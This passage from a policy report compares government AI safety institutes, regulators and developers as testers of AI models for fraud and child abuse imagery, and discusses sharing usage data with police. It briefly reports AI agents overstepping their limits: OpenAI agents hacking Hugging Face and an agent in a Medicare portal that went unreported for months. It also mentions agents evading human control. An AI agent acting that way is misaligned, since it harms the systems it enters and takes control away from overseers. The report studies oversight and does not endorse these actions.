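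According to the network's guidance, the code also requires tests to be reproducible and their results to hold outside the laboratory. The joint fraud test would have trouble meeting the second condition. Seah and colleagues more or less concede this by listing the test's unrealistic tools among the limitations.

The AI Office was one of three members that ran the joint exercise's cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

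| Body | Crime in its remit | Threat model | Tests | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Fraud and CSAM | Six stages for three frauds; a private map of how offenders make and share CSAM | Fraud advice from 14 chatbots | None; companies agree to testing |
| CAISSI (US) | Cyber, biological and chemical risks are the named examples | Its predecessor worked through chemical, biological and cyber misuse | Assessments of named models; a partner's chemistry test | None; voluntary agreements |
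| AI Office (EU) | Manipulation, which could include some fraud | Four broad risks in the code of practice | Part of the joint cyber tests | Binding law |
| International network | Fraud, in the 2025 exercise | A criminal user, or an instruction planted by a third party | 77 fraud tasks in nine languages | None; it issues guidance |

AISI has done the most detailed work on fraud but has no legal power, so it could show that a model helps fraudsters and still be unable to make the company change it. The AI Office has legal power, but its list is the least specific, so someone would first need to show that fraud belongs under one of the code's headings. Since both take part in the network, AISI's fraud tests could in principle supply that evidence.

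### Evidence about risk, or the way governments divide the work?

New evidence does not easily explain the American change. In January 2025 the institute described abuse imagery as a harm that was already happening, but five months later its successor's list omitted it. The administration had changed in between, and the new one wanted the centre to be industry's main point of contact in government and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation.

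Evidence for a narrow remit appeared later, when AISI reported that newer and larger chatbots gave fraudsters no more help than older and smaller ones. This suggests that a small team studying the most advanced models might do better to spend its time on weapons. But AISI published the finding eight months after CAISI's list came out, and the British government had added fraud and CSAM to AISI's work before AISI had published any test of either, so neither government was following results from its own institute.

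The Home Office and CAISSI also use the term "national security" differently. The Home Office includes fraud under it, whereas CAISSI's examples are all means of attack. The two governments could therefore give their institutes different work even if they agreed on every figure about fraud.

The joint test's organisers chose fraud partly because of the risk, since criminals were already using AI to write phishing emails. The choice was also practical, because they needed tasks they could adapt from public test sets, and those sets already contained plenty of fraud. A crime with no public test set, such as a long romance scam run by voice, would have been much harder to include, however serious it was.

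Leaving fraud to the police and banks is reasonable if someone there can also test the models, but the American arrangement is weak on this point. The FBI mostly learns that AI was involved when a victim mentions it, long after the developer has released the model. CAISI can test models before release, but it has been told to look at other things first. Britain has reduced this problem by having Home Office and police staff help write AISI's scenarios. The United States could do something similar by adding a few fraud investigators to its existing taskforce, without changing CAISI's remit.

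## Is a government institute better placed than a developer?

A government institute is better placed to decide which criminal uses of AI to test for and to compare different companies' models, while a developer is better placed to find out what criminals do with its own model and to stop them. Neither learns much about what happens once a message reaches its victim, and banks, police forces and charities know far more about that.

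Whether an institute or a developer is better placed depends on the crime. Anyone can ask a chatbot for advice on fraud, so the hard part of testing is knowing what a fraudster would ask and whether the answer would help him. Voice cloning tools are available to anyone with a subscription, but many come from specialist companies that have no agreement with a government institute. For CSAM, the law bars almost everyone from testing.

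In all these cases, the evidence is scattered. The developer has the invoice fraudster's requests, a bank has records of his payments, and the police have his victims' complaints. An investigator would need all three to work out how much the chatbot contributed.

### What research on evaluators recommends

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method for choosing who should design a test of an AI model. An institute can design the test alone, design it with contracted experts, or pay outsiders to do it, and a developer can design its own. The first step is to list who could do the work, given the skills, money, model access and security clearance it requires. The second is to choose whoever on that list is fast and suitably independent. If a candidate has a conflict of interest, as a developer does when it tests its own product, the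 choice depends on whether a public body would notice that the test didn't work.

Thurnherr and colleagues recommend that institutes do the work themselves when a test needs classified information and deep access to a model. When the information is mostly unclassified and testers need no special access, they recommend that institutes pay several outside groups to do it, and perhaps that governments require developers to build tests that others can verify. All the worked examples concern biological weapons and hacking.

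A test of fraud advice looks more like the unclassified examples, so by this reasoning AISI could have paid a university and a few retired detectives to build its fraud test. University researchers produced the best evidence on cloned voices and on how well a chatbot wins a stranger's trust. But AISI could call on police specialists and policy officials, and an outside team would probably have found it harder to get their help.

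The criteria fit child sexual abuse material (CSAM) less well. They treat sensitive information as a matter of security clearance, but clearance doesn't help a tester whose test would break the law. That tester needs a defence in criminal law, which none of the criteria cover.

Thurnherr and colleagues also have no separate criterion for usage data, the records of what people did with a model. They note that much of the necessary data is in private hands, but their criterion on access covers only the model. This is a serious gap for crime, because test questions drawn from real offenders' requests are likely to be more realistic than ones an official has imagined.

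The method also gives independence more weight when a harm is more important to prevent. As a rough guide to importance, the memo cites the EU's definition of a serious incident, which covers death, serious harm to health, and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A pensioner losing her savings would not obviously count. Fraud may therefore get low priority under this method, for much the same reason it falls outside the developers' frameworks.

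*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) explains why governments do some kinds of testing themselves. It compares nine systems for auditing companies in high-risk industries, mostly in the United States, and looks separately at who designs an audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only check the auditors.

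Public bodies did more where the information was sensitive, the risk was uncertain, a company's claims were hard to verify, or outsiders could suffer serious harm. Much of this applies to criminal uses of AI. A bookkeeper who pays a fake invoice never agreed to use the fraudster's chatbot, and nobody can check a developer's claim to have banned most scammers without seeing its records.

However, Stein and colleagues also found more public involvement in industries with a few large companies, and they expect public bodies to need private auditors when there are many products to check. A handful of companies make the leading chatbots, but there are too many image apps for one institute to test them all. The study describes how industries arrange audits but does not measure whether the arrangements work, so it is better evidence of what governments find practical than of what protects people.

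### The comparison by criterion

| Criterion | Who is stronger | Case that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority to test | Institute, once ministers authorise it | Testing image generators for CSAM |
| Knowledge of offenders and victims | Institute | The six-stage fraud model that police specialists checked |
| Coverage of many developers and open-weight models | Institute | The fraud test of 14 models, including uncensored ones |
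| Independence | Institute, with reservations | xAI's claims about Grok's safety on X |
| Sight of actual use | Developer | Scam workers who used ChatGPT for routine writing |
| Access to models and safeguards | Developer | The 17 days when AISI could not see new American models |
| Power to act | Developer, on its own service | ElevenLabs' suspension of the account behind the fake Biden call |
| Speed | Developer, if it chooses to act | X's restrictions on Grok's image tools |

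The institute and the developer each lead on four criteria, but the tie means little because the criteria matter at different times. The institute's strengths help most in deciding what to test and whether to believe the results, while the developer's help most once people are using the model.

### The best case for the institute

Police and Home Office officials know things about offenders that a developer can't learn from its own records, such as how a gang recruits account holders and how much its victims lost. A developer can hire a former detective, but the detective's knowledge will go out of date, and police may be reluctant to share current intelligence with a private company. AISI can ask colleagues elsewhere in government, but this still leaves gaps. Its fraud test, for example, has no stage for moving the money.

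A tester needs legal permission only when the test would otherwise be a crime. Asking a chatbot for a scam script isn't a crime, so AISI and OpenAI are equally free to do it. Even for tests involving child sexual abuse material, ministers can authorise companies as well as public bodies, so the law doesn't favour the institute. But if few organisations get permission, the institute has a practical advantage because it can examine many companies' models, while a company examines only its own.

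The institute's greatest strength is probably its ability to compare companies. Anthropic could have run AISI's fraud prompts on Claude and on other companies' models, but a result that favoured Claude would have looked like advertising.

The argument is stronger for open-weight models. Meta has little commercial reason to test a version of Llama that someone else has retrained, but an institute can download it and test it without anyone's permission. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee expects cheap open-weight models, many of them Chinese, to spread quickly, and notes that most leading models come from American and Chinese companies outside Britain's jurisdiction. Britain can't force a foreign company to cooperate as easily as a British one, but that matters less if the model is already public.

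Finally, an institute has no product to sell. It might still have made xAI's mistake of treating Grok's presence on X as a safety advantage, but it would have had no commercial reason to do so.

### The best case for the developer

A developer's main advantage is that it can see what people ask. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) argues that companies running AI applications are well placed to study their wider effects, because they may be the only ones with usage data. AISI had to guess what fraudsters would ask, whereas OpenAI could have seen in its own records that scam workers used ChatGPT to translate and polish messages, a use that would barely have affected AISI's scores.

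*AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) argues that far more money and attention go to assessing AI before release than to how it performs afterwards. As a result, there is little evidence on whether the early assessments still hold once people use the systems. For fraud, a developer could start to find out by checking whether the models that did worst in AISI's test also attract the most scammers. But it could check only its own models, and if an offender wrote with one company's chatbot and cloned voices with another's, each company would see only half of the scheme.

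The developer also controls the model. It can turn off the safeguards to see what the model would do without them, inspect its internal workings, and repeat a test whenever it likes. AISI gets some of this access by agreement, and has run hacking tests with developers' misuse filters turned off. An institute can also build capacity over time. According to Adan and colleagues, there is no record of the EU's AI Office running models in the international network's February 2025 exercise, but it ran its own cyber tests in the next one.

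A developer can act on what it finds by retraining the model, adding a filter or closing the fraudster's account, whereas AISI can only report the problem. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes evaluations as promising because a pass or fail should lead to an action chosen in advance. No published rule requires anyone to act, however high a model scores on AISI's fraud test.

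A developer can ban the invoice fraudster, but he can open another account, switch to a competitor or download a model. The developer can't arrest him or freeze his money, and it has no power over an open-weight model on his laptop, where only the police can act.

A developer can also act faster than a government institute. AISI published its fraud results for models from 2024 and 2025 in February 2026. A company that spots a new scam can respond without waiting for a publication or an act of Parliament. X could restrict Grok's image tools by changing its own software, while Ofcom had to open an investigation.

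But developers can be slow to notice problems and to report them. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks complained that companies were reporting incidents involving AI agents months after they happened (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). Her example was an OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare portal, which took months to become known. Palo Alto Networks has a commercial interest here because it sells monitoring tools, but the example is fair. If a developer can miss its own agent in a government system, it can also miss a fraudster who uses its model to write ordinary-looking invoices.

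### The case for regulators, banks, police and charities

People can stop a fraud without knowing how much a chatbot helped. A bank that delays a suspicious payment protects the customer whether or not the criminal used AI, and UK Finance credits banks' spending on prevention with part of the fall in CEO fraud. The IWF can identify abuse images without testing the model that made them. On this view, neither AISI nor the developers should be the main judge of criminal misuse, because both focus on the tool rather than the crime, which is what matters.

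Other countries already rely on regulators for specific industries. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that requirements for independent evaluation are concentrated in financial supervision and data protection rather than in laws written for AI. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates requires financial companies to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. Kenya and Nigeria have draft laws under which a regulator would accredit AI auditors. These arrangements have legal force, which AISI lacks. But a review of a bank's supplier checks whether the bank is secure, and would not reveal whether a chatbot helps someone defraud the bank's customers.

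In the same survey, only the EU's code of practice and AISI's own 2024 account of its approach called for tests of human uplift. Regulators may be good at judging whether a bank or a platform has done its job, but few are asking how much an AI model adds to what an offender could already do.

Ofcom has binding powers, but it put off using them against fraud because it didn't trust the technology. In November 2026 it dropped a plan to make online platforms detect fraud automatically, as Martin reported. It had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools that detect CSAM images, and planned to consult on other harms in 2027. That caution is reasonable, given how badly content filters did on Gressel and colleagues' simulated romance scams.

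Ofcom can also order a company to look for CSAM in private messages, but only with accredited software. The government's accuracy standards for that software took effect in September 2026, and by mid-November Ofcom had not announced any accredited tool. Someone has to test these products before a regulator can require them, and that is a job for technical specialists in government, whether they work in AISI or on the Home Office's trials of deepfake detectors.

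According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), evaluations need data, logs and model access that developers mostly keep to themselves, and companies that deploy other people's models rarely get the information they need to test them properly. A bank, for example, can see that fraud is rising without being able to tell whether a new model caused it. It would also have some reason to blame the model for fraud that its own checks missed.

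These organisations are therefore the best judges of how much harm a crime does and whether a defence works. But they are poor at predicting what an unreleased model will change, because they gather evidence only after someone has been harmed. An institute can make those predictions, but it should check them against the organisations' records.

### How independent the institute is

AISI needs companies' goodwill to see models before release. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that outside testers who depend on developers for income may give favourable assessments to keep a customer. An institute that hopes to test a developer's next model faces similar pressure because it depends on the developer for access. AISI's research agenda describes it as an "independent technical partner to labs", but independence and partnership can conflict when a result would embarrass a lab. The fraud study is somewhat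 reassuring because it named the models that did badly.

Companies and foreign governments can both withhold access. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit a model to AISI for the second time in a month, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). The White House had asked American developers to hold back new models to make sure US systems were secure before foreign partners saw them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). It reversed the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The reversal was good for AISI, but it also confirmed that Washington had controlled the decision.

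Losing early access to models would harm AISI's work on crime less than its work on weapons. Fraudsters use whatever is on sale, and AISI could test much of that with an ordinary subscription. A few weeks' delay in testing could be disastrous if a model gave someone the means to start a pandemic, but would rarely matter as much if it helped someone write scam letters. AISI's work on crime would suffer more if developers refused to turn off their safeguards for a test or to share usage data, and AISI has no legal power to make them do either.

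British ministers decide what AISI studies. They added fraud and child abuse imagery to its work in a press release and could remove them the same way. American officials similarly left abuse imagery off their own institute's new list. British ministers also want investment from some of the companies that AISI tests, including ElevenLabs.

Movement of staff between government and industry can also create conflicts of interest. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. Clifford had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research. In the letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah calls this "a clear conflict of interest" and asks what would stop commercially valuable information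 from passing between the two. Clifford does not run AISI, but AISI says in its agenda that it has hired experts from leading AI companies, so it needs good answers to the same questions about its own staff.

AISI may have good reasons for secrecy, but it makes all of this harder to judge, because a company's competitors, victims' groups and the public can't check unpublished results. AISI could show its unpublished crime results to a small panel of outside scientists and former police officers, who could say publicly whether the evidence supports its conclusions. This would not make AISI independent of ministers, but it would make it harder for them or a developer to suppress an inconvenient result.

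### The 2026 debate over its powers

The argument over AISI's legal standing became more urgent in autumn 2026. Onwurah had already asked in her letter whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. On 13 October a Commons committee questioned former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, then representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally AISI and government officials. The companies had to explain how they work with AISI, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

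Ten days later, Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, an article for PoliticsHome, asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose. Taylor wrote that it keeps Britain in touch with the United States and China as they build more powerful agents, but is treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder. A legal right to see models would end AISI's dependence on goodwill, but developers who now answer its questions freely might respond through lawyers instead.

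The government's measures of 12 October concentrated on other dangers. The Cabinet Office said it would consider ways to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules. The aim is to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities from cyber attacks and from agents that evade human control. Such a scheme might record an agent that shut down a hospital's computers but miss one that helped to empty a thousand pensioners' accounts. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, promised to "legislate wherever necessary", which could include legislating on crime later.

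The Commons committee went further in its November report, which lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Several of them bear on crime, although the report is about AI safety in general:

- **No definition of acceptable harm.** If ministers adopted a threshold like OpenAI's, fraud would fall outside the new rules just as it falls outside the company's framework.
- **No legal right to see models.** A right that covered safeguards and records of use would help AISI's work on crime more than one that covered only unreleased models.
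- **No duty to report incidents.** Developers could report large scams that they find on their services, if the duty covered them.
- **Too few safeguards for irreversible release.** This matters most for open-weight image models.
- **Weak liability and redress.** A fraud victim who can't find the criminal may want to know whether the developer owes her anything.

The committee also suggests that Britain may need five approaches at once, including criminalising the misuse of models for harm. That would add little against ordinary fraud, which is already a crime whatever tool the offender uses. It might help against people who supply tools for others to misuse, though the Fraud Act already covers supplying articles for fraud, and the new offence covers models adapted to make abuse images. Police need evidence and investigators more than they need another offence to charge.

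On 29 November AISI's directors wrote to the prime minister in de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. The next day, in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI.

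That warning bears indirectly on crime, because AISI's own fraud study found that models were of little use to fraudsters more because of developers' safety training than because the models lacked ability. If that training fails in stronger models, the study's reassuring result may not apply to them. A debate about human control is unlikely to settle whether the training will hold up, because a scam agent that follows its owner's orders perfectly is under human control.

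Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI has much to offer besides testing models before release, but should avoid overstretching its technical staff and concentrate on work where it adds something unique. Work on crime fits that description better than work on many other subjects. Several American non-profits can test a model for hacking, but they can't ask the Home Office which frauds are growing or expect a British minister to let them test for CSAM without a long argument. The risk is that staff and money will go to agents and human control instead, because those have the prime minister's attention.

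### Sharing usage data with police and institutes

AISI's research agenda has only one sentence on its plan to analyse usage data with developers and the police, and it does not explain what data would be shared, in what form or under what rules. Those details would determine how useful the plan is and how much it would reduce people's privacy.

Under the least intrusive arrangement, a developer would share only totals, and no conversation would leave the company. The developer could count the accounts it banned for fraud each quarter and sort them by AISI's stages, to show AISI how many offenders used the model to research targets and how many to write to victims. AISI could then write more prompts for the stages where offenders use AI most. The totals would leave out everyone the developer failed to catch. This would make them a poor basis for ranking companies, because a company that looked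 harder would report more crime than a careless competitor.

AISI could also ask the developer to search its own usage records. AISI would describe, say, the early stages of a romance scam, and the developer would return the number of matches with a few examples rewritten to remove personal details. Thurnherr and colleagues describe a related arrangement for designing tests, in which outside specialists work on a company's own servers. If a few AISI staff did this for usage data, they could check a sample of the matches to see whether the developer had counted honestly.

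Catching a particular offender requires more. Suppose the bank freezes the invoice fraudster's account after ten of the 1,000 firms he invoiced have paid. The bank can identify those ten, and the police can get their invoices and send the text to the developer. The developer finds the user account used to write it and a list of the other 990 firms, which the police can then warn. At the rate in the earlier example, another 70 of those firms would have paid, and he may already be opening a new bank account to collect from them.

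In this example, the search is for one account and starts from a crime that has already happened. Sending the police every conversation that looked suspicious to a developer would be quite different. Suppose a service has 10 million users, 1,000 of them fraudsters, and its software catches 90% of the fraudsters but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 honest users. The police would receive reports on 900 fraudsters and about 10,000 innocent people, or about 11 innocent people for every fraudster. Those innocent people might include novelists, people who train bank staff, and victims who had pasted in a scammer's messages to ask whether they were genuine.

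People tell chatbots about their health, marriages and debts, and many would be less candid if they thought an official might read the conversation. AISI is part of the Cabinet Office, so even a research project would bring private conversations closer to the centre of government. Ministers could also later adapt a system that finds fraudsters by what they type, with few changes, to look for protesters or journalists' sources. The agenda's plan to study how to identify "malicious user intent" adds to this concern, because intent is much harder to establish than an act.

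The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) lists privacy and the right to an effective remedy among the main rights that AI puts at risk. Both are at stake when a developer wrongly reports a customer. She might lose her account, or have the police look into her affairs, without ever learning why, which would make it hard for her to challenge the decision to report her.

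The dispute over scanning phones for abuse images suggests how hard the argument would be. According to Martin, Apple announced a scanning system in 2021 and shelved it the following year after criticism, even though public support for finding CSAM is about as strong as it could be. Ofcom acknowledges that its new approach to encrypted groups "may interfere significantly with users' privacy". A chatbot company can already read most of what its customers type, so it could share those messages without breaking encryption. Customers would want firm limits on who else can read their messages because the company already has this access.

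Some critics will also object that serious criminals would move to open-weight models and leave only honest people under surveillance. Hughes and colleagues found that offenders mostly use mainstream products, which weakens this objection for now. The objection would be stronger if open-weight models became easier to use, or if a well-publicised scheme gave offenders a reason to switch.

These objections count heavily against sending police a general feed of suspicious conversations, but much less against sharing totals. Requests about a particular crime fall in between. They would be easier to justify if police needed a judge's approval, could ask only about a reported offence, and had to delete anything irrelevant. The Online Crime Centre would be a sensible place to handle these requests, because its purpose is to combine data from police and companies. AISI could then receive the lessons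 from each case without the names.

CSAM needs separate rules because American law already requires developers to report it when they find it. Those reports identify offenders and victims but don't have to explain how a model's safeguards failed. Developers could send AISI a second report, with no images or names, stating which kind of safeguard had failed and whether they had fixed it. AISI could then check other companies' models for the same weakness. The developer that found it has no legal authority to do this and little reason to.
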